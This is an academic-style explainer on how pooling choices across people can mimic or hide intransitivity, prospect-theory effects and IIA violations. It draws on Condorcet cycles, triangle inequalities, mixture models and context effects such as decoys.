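A population of consistent people can violate even weak stochastic transitivity. The Marquis de Condorcet described the standard example in 1785. Suppose a third of the population ranks three options in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the last third in the order C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, although every person's preferences are transitive.

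The snack data contain such a cycle. A majority chose M&M's over fruit snacks, fruit snacks over Reese's, and Reese's over M&M's, each time by 18 to 13. With only 31 people, chance could easily produce margins this small, but a model of varying difficulty can't fit these shares exactly, because difficulty can move a share towards one half but not past it.

In *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*, Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021) warn more generally that people who all satisfy one theory of choice can together behave as if they satisfied a competing theory. Larger samples and replications don't help, because the problem would remain even if researchers knew the choices of the whole population.

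Still, disagreement can't explain every pattern. If a person has a consistent ranking of A, B and C, at least one and at most two of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" are true. The average number of true statements in any population of such people must therefore also lie between one and two:

$$1 \le P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2.$$

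These are the triangle inequalities. The table applies them to three patterns of shares.

| A over B, B over C, A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Sum in the triangle inequalities | Could consistent people who disagree produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84, 0.58, 0.61 (snacks) | Holds | 1.81 | Yes |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 (Condorcet) | Fails | 2 | Yes |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | Holds | 2.2 | No |

In the last pattern, 10% of people prefer B to A and 10% prefer C to B. At least 80% must therefore rank the options A, B, C and choose A over C, so a share of 0.6 is impossible.

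Allowing these people to make random errors doesn't help, as long as each person's choice probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose someone ranks the options A, B, C and chooses A over B with probability p and B over C with probability q. They must then choose A over C with probability at least as large as both p and q. So their probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to at most 1 plus the smaller of p and q, which is never more than 2. The average of this sum over such people can't exceed 2 either.

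Varying difficulty explains the pattern. A single person might think A is much better than C but find the two hard to compare. Si also shows that the hardest comparison can be identified from some shares if everyone agrees on which comparison is hardest, even if they disagree about which option is better. The shares 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 meet Si's condition, and the hardest pair must be A and C.

### Cycles in one person's choices

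The best-known evidence that individuals themselves have intransitive preferences comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell. He expected people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the two extreme gambles and take the better chance, which would make their preferences form a cycle.

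Tversky gave 18 volunteers a preliminary test and selected eight who seemed prone to such cycles. Each of the eight chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with other questions in between. Tversky counted a person as preferring whichever gamble in a pair they chose more often, and concluded that some people's preferences were predictably intransitive.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that this test takes a majority vote among one person's choices, so Condorcet's cycle can arise within a person. They imagine an adviser who lets a student suggest two meeting places and always chooses the nearer one. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days, and her three rankings by distance are Condorcet's. Over a term, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, although she follows the same sensible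 rule every day. Another adviser chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 70% of the time. These choices look more consistent, but no mixture of rankings could produce them, because any mixture that matched the two 90% figures would rank A above C at least 80% of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the triangle inequalities instead of weak stochastic transitivity. With five gambles there are 20 of these inequalities, and if the choice shares satisfy all of them, some mixture of consistent rankings can produce those shares. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated at least one inequality, but only one participant's violations were clearly too large to be explained by sampling error, and another's were borderline. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already found in 1985 that, with the correct statistics, only one of Tversky's violations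 of weak stochastic transitivity was significant.

The same team then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in each of three sets of five. One set updated Tversky's prizes for inflation, one had gambles with equal average payoffs, and one offered goods such as sandwiches and film rentals. Of the 54 resulting tests, two showed significant violations, both by the same student. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce two or three.

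These results undermine Tversky's evidence, but they don't show that the students had transitive preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all occasions, and has the opposite cycle on the other half. Their three shares are each 0.5 and sum to 1.5, the middle of the permitted range, even though their preferences are intransitive on every occasion. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but prefer transitive rankings as the simpler explanation.

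Looking at which choices a person makes together could help decide between these explanations. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out that the mixture approach assumes a new random draw of preferences for every choice. If people instead keep the same preferences for a while, a researcher could check whether their choices within that period form a cycle, which the shares over the whole experiment don't show.

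Later evidence is mixed. *Risky decision making* reports that several attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed. But in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor fitted six replications of the task with a model of how people compare gambles. They report that many individuals predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity. As the adviser shows, such violations can still come from changing but transitive preferences.

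Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found stronger signs of intransitivity with lotteries designed to elicit it, based on a paradox about which of two lotteries is more likely to pay more. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9, lottery B pays 1, 6 or 8, and lottery C pays 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, as does B against C and C against A. Someone who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In their experiment, such cycles could be the most common pattern of preferences, even after they considered explanations based on transitive but random choice. So individual cycles may be rare with Tversky's gambles but common with lotteries for which this way of comparing produces a cycle.

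### Testing disagreement against difficulty

Si's method tests whether consistent people with different tastes could have produced a given set of shares. It starts with every pattern of choice probabilities that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity for one person. Three options can be ranked in six ways, and each ranking allows a range of probabilities. For the ranking A, B, C, the probability of choosing the higher-ranked option must be at least one half in each pair, and the probability of choosing A over C must be at least as large as the other two. Si then takes all weighted averages of patterns from all the rankings. If the observed shares are among these averages, differences in taste are enough to explain them. A computer can check this without trying populations one by one, because the set of averages has flat sides and a finite number of corners. For three options, the sides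 are given by the triangle inequalities and the limits of 0 and 1.

Shares from a sample may fall outside this set by chance. The test therefore measures how far they are from the nearest point in the set and compares that distance with the distances sampling error would produce. The standard method of redrawing the data to estimate sampling error fails at the set's edges and corners, so Si uses a modified version that works there. It remains valid whether people decide afresh when a question recurs or repeat their earlier answer. In simulations with 100 people who decided afresh each time, the test detected a violation 76% of the time when the three true shares were each 0.04 beyond the boundary, but only 32% when they were each 0.02 beyond it.

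Si applied the method to the snack choices and to a larger experiment on images by Ekta Prashnani and colleagues (2018). Participants in that experiment saw two distorted versions of an image and judged which was more similar to the original. The experiment used 40 originals, each with 15 distorted versions, and collected 40 answers for every pair. Prashnani's team had fitted a pooled logit model to the answers, with one similarity score for each version.

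The table gives the percentage of option sets whose shares are incompatible with each explanation. Under "one scale", everyone has the same tastes and every comparison is equally difficult. Under "difficulty", everyone still has the same tastes, but difficulty can vary freely between pairs. Under "disagreement", tastes can differ between people, but every comparison is equally difficult.

| Shares | Options per set | One scale | Difficulty | Disagreement |
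|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | 3 | 41.8% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Snacks | 5 | 99.0% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Images | 3 | 29.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Images | 5 | 92.6% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Random numbers | 3 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Random numbers | 5 | over 99.9% | 88.3% | 95.2% |

Disagreement fits nearly all the real data. Si looked for violations in one half of the image data and tested them in the other half. They were statistically significant for only one of 22,400 sets of three images and 66 of 174,720 sets of five. Disagreement also excludes more random patterns than difficulty does, so its good fit is not simply due to greater flexibility. Si concludes that disagreement explains both experiments better than difficulty does.

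That conclusion is probably too strong, because the percentages for one scale and for difficulty don't allow for sampling error. With 31 people, a share near one half has a typical error of about 0.09. If people are nearly indifferent between three snacks, sampling error will often put a share on the wrong side of one half and create a cycle, which counts against difficulty. The same errors hardly ever violate the triangle inequalities, because three shares near one half add up to about 1.5. Some of the advantage of disagreement may come from noise in close comparisons.

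The snack experiment is also an easy test for disagreement because the same 31 people chose between all the pairs. If each of them chose consistently, their combined shares had to satisfy the triangle inequalities exactly, so we would expect a result of 0%. But the combined shares could still hide a few people whose choices formed cycles, and checking each person's choices would be a more direct test.

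A more basic limitation is that the option sets are small. Si proves that with up to five options, if a population already disagrees, letting some pairs of options be harder to compare than others doesn't allow any new patterns of shares. The proof covers a common form of difficulty that behaves like distance, so if A is easy to compare with B and B with C, then A can't be very hard to compare with C. Si's tests use sets of three, four and five options, so any shares produced by disagreement and this kind of difficulty together could also come from disagreement alone. The results therefore show that varying difficulty isn't needed to explain the shares, but they don't rule it out.

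With six or fewer options, choice shares cannot show whether people choose erratically on a single scale or always follow fixed rankings that may differ from person to person. With seven or more, they sometimes can. For example, seven options might lie in a row, with people choosing almost evenly between options one or two places apart but almost always agreeing about options three or more places apart. One erratic person could produce these shares, but no population of people with fixed rankings could. The near-even splits would require many people to reverse the order of nearby options, and too many of them would then have to reverse the order of distant options as well.

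A separate task in Clithero's experiment gives more direct evidence of disagreement. The same 31 people said ten times for each snack whether they preferred it to a 3 Musketeers bar. Nine people always preferred fruit snacks to the bar and never preferred M&M's to it, while six did the reverse. Another 11 were equally consistent, but they liked both snacks more than the bar or both less, so their answers don't show how they would rank fruit snacks against M&M's. Some people may have been repeating answers they remembered. Even so, a single erratic person could not plausibly have given all these answers, and Si's statistical test on all 17 snacks firmly rejects the hypothesis that everyone agreed about which ones were better than the bar. The image experiment has no comparable evidence, because its public data don't show which answers came from the same person.

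## Prospect theory and the median decision maker

Prospect theory is the best-known account of how people choose between risky options. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979 because people's choices between gambles regularly violated expected utility theory. Descriptions of it usually show one pair of curves and one set of numbers, as if most people shared them. Each number is the median for 25 students in Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992).

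### The median parameters

The theory has two main parts. A value function turns gains and losses, measured from a reference point such as a person's present wealth, into subjective value:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{for gains} \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{for losses} \end{cases}$$

A weighting function turns the probability p of a gain into a decision weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

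The weighting function for losses has the same form, with δ in place of γ. A gamble that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth w(p)v(x). If all five parameters equal 1, the person maximises the average payoff.

For each of 56 gambles, the 25 students chose between the gamble and a list of sure amounts. Their choices gave the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount a student finds as good as the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters for each student and reported the medians.

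| Parameter | Median | What Tversky and Kahneman took it to show |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | 0.88 each | Diminishing sensitivity: an extra $100 matters less when the sum is already large |
| λ | 2.25 | Loss aversion: losses count for roughly twice as much as gains |
| γ | 0.61 | People overweight small chances of a gain and underweight moderate and large ones |
| δ | 0.69 | The same for losses, slightly less strongly |

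Someone with all of these values treats a 1% chance of winning as if it were 5.5%, a 50% chance as 42%, and a 99% chance as 91%. This produces a fourfold pattern of attitudes to risk. The person seeks risk when a gain is unlikely, valuing a 10% chance of winning $100 at $15 when its average payoff is $10. They avoid risk when a gain is likely, valuing a 90% chance at only $68 when its average payoff is $90. With losses, these attitudes reverse. They would pay up to $13 to escape a 10% chance of losing $100, but only up to $75 to escape a 90% chance.

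The students need not have included anyone like this, and the median parameters don't even reproduce the median answers. In one question, the students stated how much they would have to stand to win to accept a coin toss that could lose them $100. Their median answer was $202, but someone with the median parameters would ask for $274, as Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang point out in *Four internal inconsistencies in Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) Cumulative Prospect Theory paper*.

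### How many people show every effect

The 1979 paper supported its argument with pairs of questions. In one pair, based on a paradox described by the economist Maurice Allais, people first chose between 2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the sure amount. They then chose between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400, and 83% took the 33% chance of 2,500. The second question is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options. Under expected utility this shouldn't matter, so anyone who took the sure amount should also have taken the 34% chance of 2,400.

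Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, calculate that between 65% and 99% of people violated expected utility, if these percentages hold for the whole population. The less popular options attracted 18% in the first question and 17% in the second. If these were different people, 35% of the population obeyed expected utility and 65% violated it. If the 17% all belonged to the 18%, only 1% obeyed it, because the 17% also violated it by switching in the opposite direction from the majority. In that case, the 17% contradict prospect theory as well, and no more than 82% of the population can have switched in the direction it predicts.

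The 1979 paper described a dozen effects of this kind, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that at most 77% of people can show all of them. They take this figure from the effect with the lowest upper limit, in which preferences reverse when gains become losses. The 77% appears to be a mistake, because 65% and 58% of people chose the more popular options in that pair, and the same calculation with those shares gives 93%.

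The ceiling of 77% still holds because several effects share a question. Five of the questions are linked in this way, and someone who shows every effect must have made the popular choice in all five or in none. Only 58% made the popular choice in one of these questions, and only 8% made the unpopular choice in another, so at most 66% can show all twelve effects. There may also be nobody who shows all twelve. Even if each effect is as common as the shares allow, the people who don't show it could be different from those who don't show the others, and together they could make up the whole population.

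These limits are wide because they use only the share for each question. Kahneman and Tversky did report that a majority of individuals showed some of the effects, including the Allais effect. The 1992 paper gives joint figures for a similar pair of questions about the stock market. Of 156 money managers, 68% made the popular choice in the first question, 77% in the second, and 53% in both. If the two choices were unrelated, we would expect 52% to make both. When choices are this weakly related, the proportion of people who show every effect falls quickly as more effects are included. Regenwetter and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ido Erev and others that counted how many individuals showed each of 14 effects and found many correlations between the effects near zero. Only 33% of its participants showed the Allais effect, so at most a third could have shown all 14.

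The median parameters leave just as much room for individual differences. Regenwetter and colleagues invented seven decision makers who all follow prospect theory exactly. Their median parameters match the published ones, and so do their median answers to six questions about loss aversion. Yet all seven depart from the standard description in at least one respect, and three have a λ below 1, the opposite of loss aversion. Some are absurd, such as one with a λ of 0.001, so they show what the medians permit and not what real people are like. A measure of how much the parameters varied between students would have ruled out the more extreme possibilities, but the 1992 paper gave none.

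Their companion paper makes a stronger claim, that at least half the participants violated prospect theory in one question. The students named the amount x that would make an equal chance of $20 or $x as good as an equal chance of $50 or $120. The worse outcome falls by $30, so the better one has to rise to compensate. In the theory, sensitivity to money never increases with the amount, and a 50% chance of the better outcome never has a weight above one half. The better outcome must therefore rise by at least $30, to $150 or more, but the median answer was $149.

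Half of the answers were thus impossible under the theory, but the median missed the permitted range by only a dollar, which rounding or a small error could easily explain. In another question, the inconsistency was almost as small: the median answer was $401, while anyone with a γ of 0.61 would need at least $403. The gap between $202 and $274 for the coin toss is much harder to explain this way.

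### A theory of each person or of a tendency?

The 1979 paper called its effects "tendencies", which suggests a claim about what people usually do. The 1992 paper is more clearly about individuals. It says that the fourfold pattern should appear in each person's data, and reports that it did for 22 of the 25 students (88%). This is higher than Regenwetter and colleagues' limits for the pattern, which run from 33% to 78%. Their limits treat percentages of choices as percentages of people who always choose that way, whereas Tversky and Kahneman also counted students who usually did. The other three students did not meet even this looser standard. One took risks in only 16% of choices about unlikely gains and 80% of choices about unlikely losses, almost the reverse of the pattern.

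Tversky and Kahneman also wrote that this does not imply high correlations across people. Those who are more cautious than others about gains need not be bolder than others about losses, because the values people put on gains and on losses can vary independently. So the theory was meant to describe individuals, with parameters that differ from person to person, and the medians were only a summary. Others later treated the medians as the theory itself, and some critics have even tested prospect theory by checking people's choices against the median parameters. For eight of the 1992 gambles about losses, these parameters predict the opposite of expected utility. But expected utility is a special case of prospect theory, so someone who obeys it would follow prospect theory exactly and still fail this test on all eight gambles.

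Regenwetter and Robinson (2017), in *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research*, had already objected to inferring preferences from what most people choose in each question. A theory can predict every majority choice even if nobody has the preferences it describes, and replicating the results doesn't solve this problem, as Chen and colleagues also warned later. The "gap" in the title is between a construct, such as a preference, and the behaviour that is supposed to reveal it.

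Hertwig and Pleskac (2018), in *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap*, agreed that individual differences matter but disputed how to handle them. In the test case, people seem to overweight a gamble's rare outcomes when they read about them and underweight them when they learn about the gamble by sampling its outcomes. Regenwetter and Robinson had reanalysed three data sets with a model that allows people to differ, and still found good evidence for this reversal.

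But Hertwig and Pleskac pointed out that people who sample for themselves also see different outcomes. Someone who draws only a few outcomes may never see the rare one and will then seem to underweight it. A model that attributes every difference in choices to preferences would get this person's preferences wrong. They also warned that a flexible model can overfit, meaning that it fits the noise in a small set of choices and then predicts new choices badly. They defended simplification as necessary to science. Prospect theory became the leading descriptive theory even though it grew out of majority choices on a small set of carefully designed questions.

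In *The construct-behavior gap revisited* (2019), Regenwetter and Robinson reply that the comment hardly addressed their main point, which was about logic. Conclusions about individuals don't follow from majority choices, even though a simplification may be useful. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang return to overfitting in *Reply to Commentaries*. The average roll of a die is 3.5, but nobody would predict a roll of 3.5 and treat the actual numbers as noise. Predicting that some drivers keep to the left and others to the right isn't overfitting either.

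This is a good answer if the differences are already known, as they are for dice and for driving. But differences in people's risk preferences have to be estimated from a limited number of erratic choices, so overfitting is a real danger. Hertwig and Pleskac were right to ask how well models that include individual differences predict new choices. But that doesn't justify statements about what "people" do when the data show only what the majority chose on each question.

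### How a mixture model finds types

A finite mixture model is a compromise between modeling one median person and modeling each person separately. It assumes that the population consists of a few types and estimates the types and their sizes together.

1. The researcher chooses the number of types and a model of choice for each. Every member of type k has the same parameters, and the type makes up an unknown share π_k of the population.
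2. For each type, the model gives the probability of all the choices that person i made. This is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices.
3. Nobody knows which type the person belongs to, so the model averages these products, weighted by the types' shares:

$$L_i = \sum_k \pi_k \prod_n P_k(y_{in})$$

Here y_in is person i's n-th choice, and L_i is that person's likelihood. A computer searches for the parameters and shares that make the product of everyone's likelihoods as large as possible.

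4. The estimates then give each person's probability of belonging to each type:

$$\tau_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_n P_k(y_{in})}{L_i}$$

Suppose 20% of people belong to a type that answers questions in line with expected utility 80% of the time, while the other 80% of people do so 40% of the time. If someone answers 7 out of 10 questions this way, that result is 4.7 times as likely from the first type, but the first type is a quarter as common, so the probability that the person belongs to it is 54%. If the person answers 28 out of 40 this way, which is the same proportion, the probability is 99%.

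A probability near 100% doesn't prove that the types exist, though, because the calculation compares only the types the researcher has provided. Someone whose true rate is 70% belongs to neither type, but would typically give 28 such answers out of 40, and the model would assign them to the first type with the same 99% probability.

### Estimated shares

Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, gave 158 students in Florida 60 choices between pairs of lotteries. Some students could win up to $15. Others received $15 at the start and could lose up to that much, so they faced the same final amounts. A third group faced both gains and losses. In their version of expected utility, only the final amounts matter, whereas in prospect theory it matters whether an outcome feels like a loss. After dropping the few choices where students were indifferent, they fitted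 a mixture of the two theories to the remaining 9,311. They estimated that expected utility accounted for about 55% of the choices and prospect theory for 45%.

These are shares of choices, not people, because Harrison and Rutström averaged over the two theories separately for each choice, whereas the formula above does so for a person's whole series of choices. About half the students may have followed each theory throughout, or every student may have switched between them.

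*Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper, 2010) classified people by how they valued many gambles with real gains and losses, using data from two Swiss experiments and one Chinese experiment. Each data set contained the same two main types. About 80% of people weighted probabilities in a clearly nonlinear way, and the other 20% came close to maximising the average payoff. The paper's model assigned nearly everyone to one type with a probability close to 1.

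Prospect theory accounts for 45% of choices in one study and about 80% of people in the other, so the percentages are hard to compare. The alternatives to prospect theory also differed. Harrison and Rutström's model used expected utility, while the other study used maximising the average payoff. A person who dislikes risk but weights probabilities correctly fits the first alternative but not the second.

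Later work added further theories. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021), in a different paper called *Risk and Rationality*, used Allais-type questions and varied how the payoffs of the two lotteries were paired. The pairing matters under salience theory, in which people pay most attention to outcomes where the two options contrast strongly. They classified 38% of people as prospect theory types, 34% as salience types and 28% as expected utility types. The types also differed as predicted in choices not used to fit the model, which is the kind of evidence Hertwig and Pleskac had asked for and is stronger than confident classification alone.

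Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, estimated all of the theory's parameters from the choices of undergraduates and MBA students who faced real losses. Most of the students seemed to consider what they would take home after a loss rather than the loss itself. The model that best described their choices kept the theory's probability weighting but dropped its reference point. Probability weighting therefore seems more robust than loss aversion, at least when researchers provide the money that participants stand to lose.

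### When types reflect the form of the model

If the shares depend on which theories a researcher includes, some of the types may be artificial. Hancock and Hess (2021) give an example from transport research in *What is really uncovered by mixing different model structures*. Suppose all travellers maximise utility, but some care much more about cost than others. A researcher fits a mixture of two types, travellers who maximise utility and travellers who minimise regret about the options they turned down. This mixture can represent two levels of concern about cost only by using the regret type for one of them, so the results show two ways of making decisions when there is only one.

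To detect this, Hancock and Hess fit each model separately to the whole sample, hold its parameters fixed, and estimate only the shares. The regret model's parameters can then no longer shift to fit the travellers whom the utility model fits badly. In simulated data, this method recovered the decision rules that had generated the choices. In the first of two real data sets, it greatly reduced the apparent differences in how people processed information. In the second, evidence remained that people differed in both their tastes and their decision rules. The method can also miss a small but genuine group, because a model fitted to everyone may describe that group poorly.

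Harrison and Rutström's estimates are open to this objection because their mixture had only one version of each theory. If all the students followed expected utility but differed in how much they disliked risk, the prospect theory part of the mixture could have fitted some of that variation. The 2010 classification is less open to the objection because its types share one model and differ only in their parameters, but it could still have split a continuous range of tastes into two groups. The near-linear 20% are the more convincing group, since they behave in a recognisable way and appeared in all three data sets.

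### Separating preferences from noise

Errors can also make a person look like an exception to a theory, or hide that they are one. Tversky and Kahneman repeated six gambles in different sessions, and the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged 0.55. If the errors in the two sessions were unrelated, only about 55% of the variance between students came from stable differences.

The psychologist David Kellen criticised the conjunction bounds for ignoring such errors. Suppose that 57% of people choose as a theory predicts, and that each person has a 30% chance of picking the option they don't prefer. Then 68% actually prefer the predicted option. Regenwetter and colleagues accept the calculation but call it one-sided, because an error rate of 70% would lower the figure to about a third. But a 70% error rate is less plausible than a 30% one, since it would mean that people choose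 against their preferences most of the time.

We can allow for errors in the Allais pair by assuming only that people choose what they prefer at least half the time. Someone who obeys expected utility prefers the popular option in only one of the two questions, so their probabilities of making the two popular choices add up to at most 1.5. The observed shares add up to 1.65. Only people who prefer both popular options can have a sum above 1.5, and their sum is at most 2, so they must make up at least 30% of the population. Errors alone therefore can't explain the Allais effect in these data, but allowing for them lowers the guaranteed minimum from 65% to 30%. For the money managers, the two shares add up to only 1.45, which people who obey expected utility could produce if they erred very often.

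*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a famous inconsistency. More people usually favour a safe option over a risky one when they choose between the two than when they state how much each is worth to them. Many psychologists have concluded that people construct their preferences for each task rather than having stable ones.

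In O'Donoghue and colleagues' model, each person has one stable value for the risky option, but choices and valuations contain different amounts of noise. Suppose values and both kinds of noise follow normal distributions, and the average person values the risky option at one unit more than the safe one. Let the variance of values across people be 1, and the noise variance be 1 in valuations and 7 in choices. Then 24% of people favour the safe option in their valuations and 36% in their choices, although nobody's preferences have changed. More noise moves the share closer to one half. Even under the strictest assumptions O'Donoghue and colleagues consider, stable preferences require only that both shares lie on the same side of one half.

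O'Donoghue and colleagues compared this prediction with 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. In 70–80% of the experiments, more people favoured the safe option when choosing than when valuing the options, but 80–90% of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences. Averages are a weak test, though. The newer experiments recorded both choices and valuations from the same people, and when the researchers linked the two, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. This stricter test assumes that preferences and noise are normally distributed and independent, so some of the rejections may come from those assumptions.

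In the linked data, people were more risk averse when choosing than when valuing in about half of the groups, and less so in the other half, so the data didn't support the usual view that choosing makes people more cautious, either. People tended to be more cautious when choosing if the task compared a sure amount with a two-outcome lottery, and more cautious when valuing if the lottery had three outcomes. A person's estimated parameters may therefore depend on how the researcher asks, which is another reason not to compare Harrison and Rutström's 45%, from choices, directly with the 80% from valuations.

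## Buses, decoys and the effect of adding an option

A transport planner may want to know what will happen when a new service opens, and a shop what will happen when it stocks another brand. A choice model then has to predict which existing options will lose people to the new one. The logit model has a very simple answer, because dividing one option's probability by another's cancels the sum over all the options:

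$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{e^{V_A}/\sum_k e^{V_k}}{e^{V_B}/\sum_k e^{V_k}} = e^{V_A - V_B}.$$

The odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. It implies that a new option takes the same proportion of every existing option's share.

### Red buses and blue buses

Suppose that half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. A pooled logit model fitted to the old shares gives the car and the red bus equal utility, and the blue bus must have the same utility as the red one. The model therefore predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, which means that one driver in three would switch to a bus. This is implausible, because the new bus offers drivers nothing new except its colour. Gul, Natenzon and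 Pesendorfer (2014) trace this objection to the economist Gerard Debreu, who raised it in 1960. Their version has two buses and a train.

More plausibly, half of the commuters still drive and a quarter take each bus. A town split evenly between committed drivers and committed bus passengers would produce these shares, even if every commuter satisfied IIA. If the drivers prefer the car to either bus with odds of 99 to 1, and the bus passengers prefer either bus to the car with the same odds, the car keeps a share of 49% when both buses run. The drivers take it 98% of the time and the bus passengers 0.5% of the time. The pooled forecast of 33% is badly wrong only when people disagree strongly, since with odds of 3 to 1 the car's share would fall to 37%.

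For a person of type t who satisfies IIA, the effect of adding option C is

$$p_t(A \mid A,B,C) = p_t(A \mid A,B)\,\bigl(1 - p_t(C \mid A,B,C)\bigr).$$

Adding C reduces each person's probabilities of choosing A and B by the same proportion. That proportion is larger for people who like C more, so in the population as a whole, whichever option those people used to choose loses a larger proportion of its share.

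The same shares could also come from a town of identical commuters who are undecided between car and bus every morning and don't care about the colour. Each of them would violate IIA. A researcher could distinguish the two towns only by observing repeated choices by the same people. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) argues that differences between people can by themselves produce IIA violations in experiments where people pick the item most similar to a target. Researchers should therefore test whether the population is homogeneous before attributing violations to the choice set. A planner who only needs a forecast can use a mixed logit model, which doesn't impose IIA on the population.

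### What averaging cannot imitate

Averaging can break IIA, but it can't break a condition called regularity, which says that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. The proof takes two lines. Anyone for whom A is the best of A, B and C must also find A better than B:

$$\{U_A > U_B \text{ and } U_A > U_C\} \subseteq \{U_A > U_B\}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s(A \mid A,B,C) \le s(A \mid A,B).$$

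This holds for any mixture of people who maximise utility, whether their utilities are fixed or vary from one occasion to the next. The population must be the same with and without C, and offering C must not change what people think of A and B.

If an experiment compares one pair with one set of three, regularity is also the only restriction. Suppose A's share falls from 50% to 40% when C is added, and B's falls from 50% to 35%. The population could then consist of 40% who always take A, 35% who always take B, and 25% who take C when it is available. Without C, this last group would split between A (10% of the population) and B (15%). The same construction works whenever neither A's share nor B's rises when C is added.

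Si gives an example that seems to contradict this. Two people, averaged together, choose x over y 45% of the time, but choose x 55% of the time once z is also available. Each has a single utility scale. But adding z raises the first person's probability of choosing x from 0.2 to 0.3 and the second's from 0.7 to 0.8, so both violate regularity even before averaging. This is possible because the version of the utility-scale model in this example allows the choice formula to change with the number of options. Averaging does create a change of favourite that neither person shows, since the pair's most popular option switches from y to x when z is added.

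### Three context effects

Psychologists have studied three ways in which a third option changes the choice between two others. Suppose people are choosing between a small, expensive phone and a large, cheap one. Each addition below is supposed to help the small phone, called the target, against the large one, called the competitor.

| Effect | What the added option is like | Example |
|---|---|---|
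| Similarity | Similar to the competitor and about as good | An even larger and cheaper phone |
| Attraction | Similar to the target but worse | A phone just as small but more expensive |
| Compromise | So extreme that the target becomes the middle option | A much smaller and much more expensive phone |

All three effects violate IIA. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) reported them even in a simple perceptual task, which suggested that they might be general features of how people decide. But a population's combined choices can violate IIA when no individual's choices do.

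The similarity effect is the easiest for averaging to imitate, because it works like the bus example. People who like large, cheap phones split between the two phones of that kind, and the small phone keeps its buyers.

The attraction effect is the hardest for a mixture of consistent people to imitate. Few people choose the added phone, or decoy, because it is plainly worse than the target. Suppose the target and competitor split the choices evenly before the decoy is added, and 2% of people then choose the decoy. A mixture of consistent people obeys regularity, so the target can still get at most 50% of all choices, which is about 51% of the choices that go to the two original phones.

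The compromise effect lies in between. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Tversky and Simonson with cameras of low, medium and high price and quality. One group, offered only the low and medium cameras, chose each about equally often. In a second group, which was also offered the high one, about half chose the medium camera and a quarter chose each of the others. Among people who chose either the low or the medium camera, the share choosing the medium one therefore rose from about half to about two thirds.

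Two kinds of buyer who both satisfy IIA could produce these rounded shares. Half always buy the medium camera, while the rest never buy it and split evenly between the cheapest and the best when both are available. Such buyers might exist if, for example, some people think mid-range cameras are poor value. But people who want the best camera would more usually prefer the medium one to the cheapest. The best camera would then take its buyers from the medium one, so differences in taste would work against the compromise effect and could even hide it.

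### Groups that nobody measured

J. Wesley Hutchinson, Wagner Kamakura and John Lynch showed in *Unobserved Heterogeneity as an Alternative Explanation for “Reversal” Effects in Behavioral Research* (2000) that combining data from different groups of consumers can produce certain context effects even if none of the groups shows them. Randomly assigning people to conditions doesn't prevent this, because it makes the conditions comparable but leaves the same mixture of consumers in each.

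The problem also affects crossover interactions, in which a treatment has opposite effects under two conditions. Suppose a detailed advert makes half of shoppers 20 percentage points more likely to buy a camera and 4 points more likely to buy a kettle. It makes the other half 4 points less likely to buy a camera and 20 points less likely to buy a kettle. On average, the advert raises camera sales by 8 points and lowers kettle sales by 8. Every shopper either likes detail for both products or dislikes it for both, but a researcher who saw only the averages would naturally look for a reason why detail helps to sell cameras but not kettles.

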